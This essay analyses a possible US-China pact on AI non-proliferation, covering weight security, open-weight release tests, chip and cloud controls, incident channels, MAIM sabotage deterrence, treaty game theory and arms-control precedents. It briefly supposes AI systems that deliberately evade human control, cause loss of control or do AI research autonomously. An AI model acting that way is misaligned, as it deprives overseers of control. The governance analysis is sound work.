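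*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) contains the most developed list of measures. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They propose tracking chips, securing model weights, checking customers, and not publishing the weights of models with expert skill in virology. They combine these measures with a threat to sabotage rival projects, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Other proposals add warnings about incidents.

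The table assumes that the parties agree on non-proliferation and nothing else.

| Object | What a party would have to do | What it would remain free to do |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Make developers protect their most dangerous models against thieves and disloyal staff | Build models of any size and use them in its armed forces |
| Open-weight releases | Test models for serious biological and cyber capabilities, and forbid publication of those that fail | Publish the rest, and sell supervised access to those that fail |
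| Cloud customers | Make providers identify customers and refuse those on an agreed list | Rent computing power to anyone else, and use any amount itself |
| Chips | Check who receives exported chips, and prosecute diversion to listed states or groups | Make and buy as many as it can, and refuse to sell to the other party |
| Incidents | Tell the other party quickly about thefts, loss of control and major attacks | Decide alone how to respond, and keep technical details secret |

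At one byte per parameter, the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, take up 2.8 terabytes. A file that size fits on a single hard drive and takes about six hours to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. If a laboratory capped outgoing traffic at a hundredth of that speed, stealing the file over the network would take 26 days, and someone would be more likely to notice. Other precautions include vetting staff and limiting how many can copy the weights.

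Hendrycks and colleagues consider it implausible that a company could keep out a superpower's spies, so they aim for security against weaker thieves. That goal suits a pact between rivals, since neither would have to stop spying on the other. But it leaves out the most capable thieves, so a promise by China to guard its own laboratories would not help an American company worried about Chinese espionage.

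The rule on **open-weight releases** is the hardest to draft. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on advanced open-weight models, notes that users can remove a released model's safeguards with further training, and that no common standard exists for deciding which models to publish. It recommends tiers of release that depend on demonstrated safety. A treaty's test would have to measure what a model can do after a determined user has removed its refusals. It would also need a margin for error, because a model that passes could become dangerous months later. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that developers can improve a finished model considerably with new techniques and supporting software.

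Compliance would be unusually easy to check, because American and Chinese officials could download the other country's new releases and test them the same day. The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) recommends open-weight models as a subject for cooperation partly for this reason. It proposes starting with a working group of technical and policy experts, which might later produce shared standards and perhaps red lines for closed models too. But by the time officials can download a forbidden model, everyone else can too, so a pact would need to require testing, or at least notice, before release.

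Some of these mechanisms already exist. GCSP describes a June 2026 executive order that directs American agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release. China's technical standards also point towards testing before deployment. But the American order explicitly rejects mandatory licensing, so it would not enable the US government to keep a promise to stop a release.

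A national ban would also have limited reach. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that American law can reach hosting sites such as Hugging Face and the big cloud companies, but not offshore facilities, and that the remedy is international cooperation, particularly with China. Even then, a French developer such as Mistral could publish a model that American and Chinese companies were barred from releasing. One serious breach might defeat the rule, because once a model with a dangerous skill is public, withholding a second model with the same skill achieves little. Since open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, drafters would have to agree on the limit before anyone was ready to publish a model that exceeded it.

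They would at least have few companies to deal with. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay, estimates that perhaps two dozen organisations across both countries are at the frontier, and argues that rules will become harder to apply as capable open-weight models spread.

**Cloud customers.** Customer checks work better against people who train models than against people who only run them. A 2.8-terabyte model fits in the memory of about 35 H100s, or five ordinary servers, and renting five servers is too common to attract attention. To catch misuse on that scale, a provider would have to monitor what its customers were doing, which many customers would refuse to accept, or know in advance whom to turn away. Chan's exchange of information about would-be attackers could supply the names. American providers would presumably be wary of a list that Beijing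 could add dissidents to, so the parties would need to agree on evidence for each entry.

**Chips.** A terrorist group that only wants to run a stolen or published model needs few chips, so controls on large shipments would mainly affect states and well-funded organisations. These controls would also be awkward to include in a pact with China, a major destination for smuggled chips. The United States would be asking China to help stop chips being diverted to others while still denying China the same chips. China might agree to help stop shipments to North Korea or a criminal network, but it has little reason to help enforce the American control list.

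**Incidents.** GCSP suggests a reporting deadline of about 72 hours, similar to the one already in New York's AI law, and a common definition of incidents that covers theft of model weights, harmful autonomous cyberattacks, failures of biological safeguards and significant loss of control. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* would add routine exchanges of information and a joint review after each incident, with a structure adapted from existing US-Chinese military talks on safety at sea. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, which makes incident reporting the obligation closest to existing practice.

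It is also the least demanding, although a government that reports a theft has to admit that its security failed, and its rival may learn from the report which model to look for. The parties would probably report attacks by outsiders quite readily, but report their own laboratories' mistakes late or vaguely.

### Exchange without common rules

Some specialists think even this list is too ambitious for now. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan (2026) doubts that the two countries can currently agree on binding rules with real force. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks for its own reasons and both share information that helps them do so, with any binding agreements as a bonus.

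Sheehan thinks the most useful exchange would be about testing, for instance how to find out whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade human control. Knowing how to test for a capability can also help people build it. His rule of thumb is that a technique that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable is probably worth sharing, even with an adversary. He thinks the United States could learn in return from China's experience of registering and testing models, though he would not copy Chinese censorship.

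The talks would also show each side how seriously the other takes a risk. Sheehan expects American officials to notice whether their Chinese counterparts understand the problem and have worked on it. He does not expect them to believe their counterparts' promises, but understanding and prior work are harder to fake over a long technical discussion. Without such contact, each government will tend to assume that the other has abandoned safety to win the race.

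This approach would not stop anyone from publishing a dangerous model, and Sheehan admits that it may be insufficient. But it could produce the shared tests that a release rule would need, and it requires neither government to give up anything first. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* takes a similarly modest view. It considers two proposals too ambitious for the next phase of talks: the analyst Paul Triolo's red lines on model theft and non-state misuse, and the former official Chris McGuire's modest constraints on both countries' AI capabilities.

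American hawks worry instead that talking may itself be a concession. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* reports their view that China has little incentive to give anything up and gains from long negotiations that delay changes to the status quo. Their concern is a reason to set deadlines for specific results, such as a working incident channel, and it is stronger for treaty negotiations than for exchanges of testing methods.

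### Open weights as a business

Despite the shared interest in denial, a ban on dangerous releases would probably affect leading Chinese companies much more than OpenAI or Anthropic. The two American companies already keep the weights of their leading models secret, while several leading Chinese companies compete by publishing theirs. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models*, observes that people have been predicting a Chinese crackdown since January 2025, yet the releases have continued, and closed American models now face competition from cheaper ones that customers can adapt and run themselves.

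Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and within a day it had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 on a widely watched leaderboard for front-end coding, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). The next day Xi Jinping urged an audience in Shanghai to encourage open source. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask for compensation before agreeing to restrict releases like this one, and the obvious compensation would be chips. Sheehan rejects that trade because he thinks a government that treats safety as a concession will pursue it half-heartedly. He would walk away if that trade were all China wanted.

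Beijing may restrict releases for its own reasons. The Wire China suggests that limits may now be necessary, and Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* reports that China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and available only to approved users, for fear that the United States would use them to attack Chinese networks. If that is right, the two countries might end up with similar rules without agreeing on them. A pact recording what both already do would be a modest achievement, but it would make it more awkward for either to reverse course.

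A narrower rule would also burden Chinese companies less. If it covered only models that fail a biological or cyber test, they could keep publishing nearly everything they sell. They might also remove dangerous biology from the training data and publish a model that passes. This would be harder for cyber capabilities, because a model that is very good at programming tends to be good at finding flaws in programs, and programming is one of the things customers want most.

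### The states left out

A US-Chinese pact could look to the Indian or Brazilian government like two suppliers agreeing to keep the best models for themselves. GCSP notes that India and many countries in the Global South judge AI governance largely by who has access to frontier models and on what conditions. Open-weight models are particularly valuable to them because no foreign company can switch off a model that runs on their own computers.

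The strength of this objection depends on the obligation. Nobody has a legitimate claim to stolen weights, and hardly anyone would object if Washington and Beijing warned each other about accidents. But chip controls and release rules do limit what law-abiding users can get. The Strategic Foresight Group, whose report GCSP discusses, would limit international rules to four extreme risks: cyber escalation, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of control. That helps, but "mass manipulation" is vague enough to cover much ordinary political speech, so a pact would probably be better without it.

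The parties could also offer something in return, such as guaranteed, supervised access to models that are too dangerous to publish. Poorer countries would still depend on a foreign supplier, but they would have more than a promise that the restrictions were for their own good. The two governments have a practical reason to make this offer, because they need other countries to stop developers there from publishing what the pact forbids.

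### The race between the parties

Even if every party kept its promises, the United States and China could continue racing to build superintelligence, because none of the five obligations would slow either country down. The Center for American Progress argues that efforts to control AI need time above all, and that the two countries should create that time by "pacing the frontier". Some advocates of a narrow pact would accept the lack of a slowdown in order to get any agreement, but it means that the pact does very little about loss of control inside a leading laboratory.

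Hendrycks and colleagues try to restrain the race with MAIM, under which a state that sought sole control of superintelligence would have to expect rivals to sabotage its project before it succeeded. Rivals might covertly spoil training runs, launch cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, strike data centres. The chief example of such a bid for control is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research fully autonomously. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that states will be tempted to sabotage each other anyway, and that clear warnings, gradual escalation and some mutual transparency would make this less dangerous.

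Critics doubt that governments could tell when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, which American analysts might mistake for a sprint to superintelligence. Analysts could also miss a real sprint, because better algorithms are harder to see than data centres. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with its R1 model in January 2025. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that such errors are a danger of any race to superintelligence. They expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, and think that somewhat ambiguous red lines can still deter. Their point about races is fair, but a standing threat of sabotage gives a government another reason to hide its progress and makes a false alarm more dangerous.

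MIRI raises a different problem, which is that sabotage may only delay a project. Developers can restart a damaged training run from the last good copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the war games described in MIRI's essay, mutual sabotage slowed both countries but never stopped them, though the sample was small. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that delay is useful, that protecting a project against attack uses up resources, and that a rival willing to accept that burden has revealed its intentions. MIRI would prefer to set red lines earlier, at chip factories and large concentrations of compute. These are easier to monitor, but such red lines would bring back many of the limits that a narrow pact was supposed to avoid.

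It is also unclear whether anyone would believe the threat. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubts that sabotage can deter as nuclear weapons do, partly because the victim may not know who was responsible. Hendrycks and Khoja reject this objection because the aim is to disable a project in advance and the attacker need not be identifiable. The RAND critics Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Covert attacks on one project would require much less, but they are also the easiest for a developer to recover from.

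Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so he sees less reason for a sudden preventive war. He would have the two countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI development, make their societies and computer systems more resilient, and coordinate against shared dangers such as terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also favours resilience over sabotage. If Mazarr is wrong about the pace, a country might break its promise not to attack at the first sign that its rival is gaining a decisive lead. But his approach fits a non-proliferation pact better than MAIM does, because a government that expects its rival to sabotage its data centres will hesitate to tell that rival when something goes wrong there.

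## Theory: when a small group of states can keep a bargain

No world government exists to make states keep their word, so an international agreement lasts only while it is what economists call self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers keeping it to leaving or cheating. Much of the theory comes from work on pollution, where every country benefits when another cuts its emissions but would rather leave the cutting to others. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) models the problem both as a single decision about joining and as a game that countries repeat indefinitely. Restraint in AI has a similar structure if one country's caution makes every country safer but only that country gives up the profits and military advantages.

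### Ten states and a training limit

Suppose that ten identical states each decide whether to abstain from training models above a certain size. Abstaining costs a state 3.5, in whatever units it uses to weigh money against safety. Each abstention gives all ten states a benefit of 1, including the state that abstains. These are the simple linear payoffs of Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*. If *z* states abstain:

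- a state that abstains gets *z* − 3.5
- a state that does not abstain gets *z*

A state that abstains alone gets −2.5, so without an agreement nobody does it. If all ten abstained, each would get 6.5.

States now choose whether to sign a treaty, and the signatories then decide together whether to abstain. Three signatories would get −0.5 each by abstaining, so they would not abstain. Four would get 0.5 each, so they would. None of the four would gain by leaving, because the other three would then stop abstaining and the leaver would get 0. But a fifth member would get only 1.5, compared with 4 if it stayed outside, so any member of a five-state treaty would gain by leaving. The only stable treaty therefore has four members, who get 0.5 each, while the six outsiders get 4 each.

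More generally, the stable number of members is the smallest whole number above the ratio of the cost of abstaining to the benefit of each abstention. Uncomfortably, this means the stable group can shrink when abstaining becomes more beneficial or less costly.

| Cost of abstaining | Benefit to each state from one abstention | Members of the stable treaty | Total gain if all ten abstained | Total gain from the stable treaty |
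|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 1 | 4 | 65 | 26 |
| 3.5 | 2 | 2 | 165 | 33 |
| 9.5 | 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

When restraint becomes more valuable, two states are enough to make a treaty worthwhile, and the other eight can stay out. All ten sign only when the treaty is barely worth having, because it would then collapse if even one state left. Barrett concludes that states can keep a worldwide bargain only when the total gains from it are small.

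Threatening to retaliate over many years does not raise the limit above four, because retaliation also hurts the states that carry it out. Suppose a member cheats once and then makes amends by abstaining for a round while the others do not. Each of the others gets 1 in that round. If they forgave the cheat immediately, each would get 0.5 in a treaty of four but 1.5 in a treaty of five. The members of a treaty of four would therefore carry out the punishment, but those of a treaty of five would rather forgive, and a state considering cheating would know this.

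The size of the stable group depends on the payoffs. In an example from the FAO, the UN's food agency, ten countries choose how much pollution to cut, and each further cut costs more. Three countries form a stable group and achieve only about 12% of the possible gain. With other payoffs, the stable group can range from no countries to all of them. Some later models produce large coalitions with large gains, for instance when states expect a defection to delay any new agreement for a long time. These games therefore strongly tend to produce small coalitions, but don't always do so. For a compute agreement, this suggests that a licensing scheme whose only reward is a safer world would attract a few members, while other states would encourage it without joining.

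### Making it costly to stay out

Suppose the members also deny outsiders something valuable, such as advanced chips. When nine others abstain, a state gets 6.5 by joining and 9 minus the penalty by staying out, so it joins if the penalty is at least 2.5 (assuming indifferent states join). This threshold is the same whether the club has four members or nine, because it equals the cost of abstaining minus the benefit a state gets from its own restraint. With a penalty that large, once four states have formed the club, the other six join too.

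In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) tested this idea in a 15-region model of the world economy. Members of his club adopt a minimum carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from outsiders. Without a tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. At $25 a ton, a tariff of 2 or 3% brought in every region. At $50, a 5% tariff achieved more than 90% of the possible gains. At $100, even a 10% tariff left some regions outside, because the cost of joining rises steeply with the carbon price while the harm from the tariff does not.

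This is a problem for the most demanding compute treaties. Losing access to chips might persuade a country to license its AI developers, but would be much less likely to persuade it to give up advanced AI. A halt also makes joining less rewarding, since a member could buy chips again but could not use them to train large models.

Chip denial also differs from a tariff in what it costs the members. Most sanctions hurt the countries that impose them, but a small tariff can benefit them by making foreign sellers accept lower prices. In Nordhaus's example of a $25 carbon price and a 4% tariff, the United States would lose $8.2 billion a year by joining if there were no tariff, and gain $44.1 billion with one. About 70% of this change comes from the tariffs the United States would impose on others, and the rest from avoiding tariffs itself.

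Members that refuse to sell chips to outsiders get no such bonus, but they lose little in a shortage because other members will buy those chips. A strict limit on training could change that, since members would need fewer chips just as the treaty required them to turn foreign customers away. Chipmakers would then have a strong reason to lobby for exceptions. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns more generally that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy.

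The ten-state example also assumes that no outside supplier can replace the chips. If Huawei or another company could make up 40% of an outsider's loss, a penalty of 2.5 would fall to 1.5, and members would need a penalty of about 4.2 to have the original effect. Nordhaus likewise assumes that outsiders do not retaliate. China could restrict its own exports to the club's members, which would make them less willing to continue.

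The penalty must also end when a state joins. China gains little by accepting the members' rules if they would still deny it the best chips because it is a military rival. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement promises to restore access, but that promise would have to hold even under governments that want to keep China behind regardless of what it does about safety. The chip controls that hurt most may therefore be poor incentives, because a government that values them for holding back a rival will not want to lift them.

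Finally, real states are very unequal, and a penalty's size depends on who imposes it. Suppose that each member's refusal to trade costs an outsider 0.5. Four members can impose a penalty of only 2, so a fifth state still prefers to stay out. But if two outsiders joined at the same time, each would get 2.5 instead of 2, and the penalty would be large enough to bring in the rest. *International Cooperation and the International Commons* (Barrett 1999) points out that sanctions can make joining a treaty resemble a coordination game, in which each state wants to join if enough others do.

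A chip coalition could avoid the slow start, because the five countries that Belfield lists could impose nearly the whole penalty by themselves. But the unequal distribution of compute also works against such a coalition. An agreement among nine small states would achieve very little without the United States, since most of the world's compute would be outside it.

Members could instead pay outsiders to join, perhaps with a share of the benefits of AI. Scholefield and colleagues considered such benefits one of the most promising incentives for their treaty, but Barrett argues that payments alone have virtually no effect on how much cooperation states can enforce, because somebody then has to make the rich countries pay. Nordhaus adds that arguing over shares can break up a coalition. Suppose three states divide a gain of 300 equally, so that each gets 100, and a majority can change the division.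 Two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, and the third can then make one of them a better offer. A simple rule, such as equal access to chips for every compliant state, would leave less to argue about.

### Breadth and depth

States comply with most of the treaties they sign. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that this is mainly because treaties ask for little that states would not have done anyway. For example, Barrett noted in 2008 that almost every country belonged to the UN climate convention and that compliance was perfect, but the convention did not require anybody to cut emissions. Some legal scholars take high compliance as evidence that enforcement matters little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom disagreed, arguing that deep treaties, meaning those that change behaviour a lot, need enforcement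 because they create more temptation to cheat.

A broad compute treaty could also easily achieve high compliance without changing what states do. If a hundred states promised not to train above 10³⁰ FLOP next year, all of them would probably comply, because none had planned such a run. The limit might bind later, or better algorithms might make it irrelevant. Until it binds, high compliance would not be evidence that the treaty restrains anyone.

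*Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), by the same three political scientists, argues that founders who begin with a few committed members and admit others later can achieve deeper cooperation than founders who invite everybody at once. Suppose five states want limits of strength 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and the majority decides. If all five found the treaty together, the limit is 6, the middle state's preference. If the two states that want the strictest limits begin at 9 and can veto any weakening, later applicants have to accept 9 or stay out. This supports starting a compute agreement among allies, provided membership is valuable enough for the others to accept rules they did not write. This approach would suit Japan or South Korea better than China, which would be unlikely to accept a finished text from an American-led club.

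Gilligan replied in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004) that the conflict between breadth and depth depends on an unstated assumption that all members must adopt the same policy. If members can accept different levels of commitment, admitting a reluctant state does not weaken the others' commitments. Under a licensing agreement, for example, states with large AI developers could examine training runs, while states with only data centres could identify customers and report chip purchases.

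Gilligan's reply is convincing for licensing, where each extra commitment adds something. It is less convincing for a halt, because a country allowed a higher ceiling would become the obvious place to train the forbidden model. It also does not remove the free-riding in Barrett's game, since a state may prefer to promise nothing even when the treaty offers it an easy commitment. But most countries have no developer near the frontier and could accept even a strict ceiling while giving up little. An AI treaty might therefore have an impressive number of members even though two or three of them provided almost all of its depth.

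### When one defector can ruin the pact

A narrow non-proliferation pact does not fit the ten-state game very well, because its benefits do not grow steadily with each state that joins. If two countries have a model that can help a novice make a pathogen, and one of them publishes it, the other's secrecy achieves almost nothing. Suppose withholding the model costs each country 3.5 in lost business and each gains 5 if both withhold it, for a net gain of 1.5 each. A country that broke the pact would save 3.5 but lose 5, so neither can free-ride on the other and they need no penalty to hold the pact together.

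That is a stronger position than any coalition has in Barrett's game, but it weakens quickly as more countries acquire the capability. If each country with the capability independently has a 90% chance of finding secrecy worthwhile, the chance that all of them do is 81% with two countries and 35% with ten. So a narrow pact works best early, among very few holders. A halt to superintelligence depends on every participant in much the same way, because one project that continued could endanger everybody. Nordhaus cautions that his results may not apply to damage with a catastrophic threshold.

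*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) treats the regime as collusion between the superpowers, which were rivals but both wanted to stop other states from getting the bomb. Each had the most influence over its own allies and clients, and restraining them was more attractive if the other superpower did the same. On this view, the NPT depended on the two superpowers preferring to impose the rule together rather than compete by arming their friends. It did not depend on goodwill between them or on every member's devotion to disarmament.

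In an equivalent AI pact, the United States would restrain developers and cloud companies in allied countries, while China did so at home and among its own partners. The model suggests that such a pact can survive considerable hostility between the two countries. But in the nuclear case, the superpowers could watch for reactors and weapons tests, and they had years to put pressure on a client that was trying to build a bomb. A developer can publish an AI model in an afternoon. The United States and China would also have to restrain private companies, and Beijing would have to value the shared interest more than its developers' open-weight business in the few AI models the pact covers.

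Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, explains why the great powers combined a standard treaty with private deals and excluded some states. The treaty is enough for states that have little need for nuclear weapons. Others also want a private deal, such as a security guarantee, and a few would demand so much that the great powers do better to exclude them.

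A chip coalition would probably develop in a similar way, with standard terms for most buyers and special terms for countries like France or the United Arab Emirates, which have AI ambitions of their own. China may demand more for joining than a coalition of American allies would accept. A narrow pact can tolerate fewer exclusions, because a single state outside it could let a dangerous model be copied widely. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside the NPT and built nuclear weapons, but they did not supply them to terrorist groups.

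### Seeing enough without revealing too much

The argument so far assumes that members can see who is abstaining. Barrett shows that under this assumption, a penalty large enough to stop a state from leaving will also stop it from cheating, because the worst the other members can do to a cheater is treat it as an outsider. But if a state can cheat unseen, it can stay in the treaty and cheat without being penalized.

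*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why governments so often refuse to let inspectors in. In its model, one state may secretly arm and another wants to be sure that it does not. Inspections make a violation easier to catch, but they may also reveal weaknesses that the inspecting state could exploit in a war or an arms race. If deterring cheating requires more monitoring than the monitored state can safely allow, no deal is possible, even though both sides would be better off with one.

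Faster technology can make an agreement impossible by raising the chance of detection needed to deter cheating. Suppose that a secret project costs 1 a year and would be worth 50 if it succeeded. A state that keeps the agreement receives a reward worth 20, which it loses if the other side catches it cheating or the project succeeds. If the project has a 10% chance of succeeding each year, an 11% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If the chance of success doubles to 20%, the necessary chance of detection rises to 31%. If the monitored state can tolerate only enough openness for a 25% chance of detection, the agreement is possible in the first case but not in the second.

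Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in arms races that account for almost 40% of all military spending over two centuries. In their most striking case, Iraq had suspended its programmes to make weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to have Saddam Hussein overthrown, and the inspectors wanted access to his palaces and to the security office that both hid weapons work and protected him. Recordings of his meetings show officials discussing the danger this access posed to him. Americans took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the disagreement contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, by contrast, the great powers could limit battleships because spies could count them in the shipyards without agreed inspections.

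Like a battleship, a large data centre takes a long time to build and shows up in satellite pictures. The theory suggests that rivals could agree fairly easily to limit such sites, but that limits on what the chips inside compute would be harder to agree on. An inspector who reads the code and data for a training run, as the MIRI draft requires, may learn how to build a better model at home, and the same building may be doing military work. A threat to sabotage rival projects makes this worse, because an inspector's report on a data centre would also help an attacker.

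Stricter limits also need more inspection. Coe and Vaynman observe that a cap of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less intrusive monitoring than a ban, because one hidden weapon changes the balance less. By the same reasoning, a secret training run might be decisive under a halt, but would gain a country relatively little under a licensing agreement that let everyone keep large models.

Coe and Vaynman suggest three things that could ease the trade-off: an outside monitor that reports only whether a state is complying, better ways of watching from a distance, and greater openness in the countries concerned. The monitor has to be trustworthy, but the CIA reportedly penetrated the inspection teams in Iraq. Better sensors may not help either. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that technologies such as small satellites and AI can improve espionage as well as monitoring, in which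 case more transparency would still greatly reduce a state's security. Collecting less information is a more promising approach. In the 1980s the superpowers agreed to inspect missile production after American officials devised a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing details of other missiles.

Officials can check compliance with most of a narrow pact by testing published models, without entering a laboratory. The promise to protect unpublished weights is the exception, because a developer would have to show a rival's experts how its security works to prove that it is good. The parties would probably have to take that promise on trust, which is easier when each has its own reasons to guard the weights.

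### Promises made before a shift in power

Progress in AI could change the payoffs in all these models. In the ten-state example, suppose advanced AI models become more valuable, so that each state gives up 6 by abstaining instead of 3.5. The original four members would then each have a net loss of 2, so they would stop abstaining. A stable treaty would need seven members, and the penalty that brings in every state would double from 2.5 to 5.

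*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) formally studies the related problem of how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, which would give them less reason to attack first. One difficulty, which the paper calls the power shift problem, is that the promise has to remain credible after the United States has become far stronger, when a fine or a damaged reputation that would deter it today might seem trivial. The other, the type shift problem, is that governments change, and a leader who meant the promise may have a successor who does not. A signal that would convince a rival if American intentions were fixed can fail once the rival allows for this.

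Patell and Guest think that reassurance is hardest if everyone is certain that only the United States will get decisive new capabilities. It is more feasible if rivals doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would want to use it against them. They consider costly signals, as well as measures that would make aggression difficult or impossible even for a government that wanted it. Many of these measures depend on technology that does not yet exist.

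Their subject is the use of AI rather than limits on training it, but the same doubts would apply to a compute coalition. A country that stays below a threshold today is also promising to stay below it later, when crossing it might bring enormous power. Controls built into the chips would help because a new government could not cancel them just by announcing it. A narrow pact is less exposed to this problem, since a country that becomes much more powerful has no new reason to let terrorists have its models.

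## Case histories: arms control treaties as precedents

Governments have already tried most of the measures in these proposals, including limits for a few powers, inspections, and penalties for states that do not join. The oldest relevant precedent is a limit on battleships.

### Battleships by ratio

In February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty in Washington to stop a race in capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The official text, in the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), limits the size of each fleet and of each ship. The United States and the British Empire could have 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The United States gave up 28 ships, 13 of them still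 under construction, although it could convert two of them into aircraft carriers.

The limit on individual ships, which applied to everyone equally, resembles a cap on a single training run. Limiting total tonnage was more like capping a country's whole stock of compute, which requires some countries to accept a smaller share. Japan accepted 60% of the American figure. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, its naval minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that the Americans would have to shrink their fleet in return. The United States, Britain and Japan also promised not to build new fortifications on many Pacific islands, which made it hard for the American navy to operate near Japan. A history quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2012) concludes that this gave Japan unchallengeable control of East Asian waters.

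*The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, in The National Interest, reports that Japanese naval leaders objected to limits that stood in the way of expansion. EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* attributes Japan's refusal to extend the naval treaties to its second-class status. China would have much more to resent if a treaty froze national stocks of compute in the proportions that Epoch AI estimates for purchases since 2022, because it would get about 14% of the American total. Equal caps on training runs would keep such a ratio out of the treaty, but the United States could still do far more runs at once.

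Navies soon competed in areas the treaty did not limit. It restricted cruisers to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit their number, as the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* points out, and the major navies built them up to the permitted size. In 1930 the three largest naval powers agreed in London to limit total cruiser tonnage as well. AI developers under a cap would also have reason to train just below it and spend their remaining compute on uses the treaty allowed, such as letting finished models work longer on each problem.

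The parties told each other the names, dimensions and tonnage of new capital ships and aircraft carriers, but the treaty provided no inspectors. Counting warships is much easier than measuring their tonnage. In 1936 an explosion forced the Italian cruiser Gorizia into a British dock at Gibraltar, where dockyard staff found it was well over 10,000 tons. Naval Gazing (2019), a blog on naval history, accepts that cheating was extensive but argues that it is unfair to call the treaties ineffective.

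Japan ended the Washington treaty legally. Any party could terminate it for all five, at the end of 1936 or later, by giving two years' notice, and Japan gave notice in December 1934. Costlow (2022) argues in *Five Arms Control Lessons* that the treaty had only endorsed what governments already wanted. Britain, for example, had told its armed forces in 1919 to budget on the assumption that no great war would come for ten years. Costlow's argument explains both the signing and the collapse quite well, but it understates what the treaty did, because a government that wants to save money on battleships still needs some assurance that its rivals will save too.

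Battleships were fairly easy to limit because they took years to build, earned no money and could not be copied quickly. The parties to the Washington Naval Treaty scheduled a conference on technical developments after eight years, which was reasonable for ships. But if better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a given AI model by two-thirds every year, the requirement would fall by a factor of 3⁸, or about 6,600, over eight years. A developer under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP could then train a model that would have needed about 6.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP when the cap took effect.

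A lesser-known clause of the Washington Naval Treaty may be a good model for AI. It let shipyards in member countries build warships for non-members, but only within the size and gun limits that applied to members. A chip coalition could similarly sell to non-members on the terms its own members accept, including the same tracking and limits on networking. This would be easier to defend than refusing to sell at all.

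### Counting missiles

Satellites can photograph a missile silo but can't show how many warheads are on the missile inside. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, therefore assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile. Every Soviet SS-18 counted as ten warheads, even if it carried fewer. The treaty limited each side to 6,000 warheads by this count, on no more than 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers.

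New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, capped deployed strategic warheads at 1,550 for each country. It counted the actual number of warheads on each missile but counted every bomber as one warhead. Sixty bombers that could carry 16 weapons each therefore counted as 60 warheads instead of 960. The negotiators accepted this because bombers are slow and unsuited to a surprise attack, and because counting bombs in storage would have required far more intrusive inspections.

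Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged data twice a year and gave every missile a unique identifier. Each could make up to 18 inspections a year at short notice. On a typical visit to a missile base, the inspectors chose one missile, and the hosts opened its nose to show the warheads under covers. The inspectors could count the covered objects without learning how the warheads worked. This procedure is about the best example of Coe and Vaynman's recommendation to show compliance while revealing little else.

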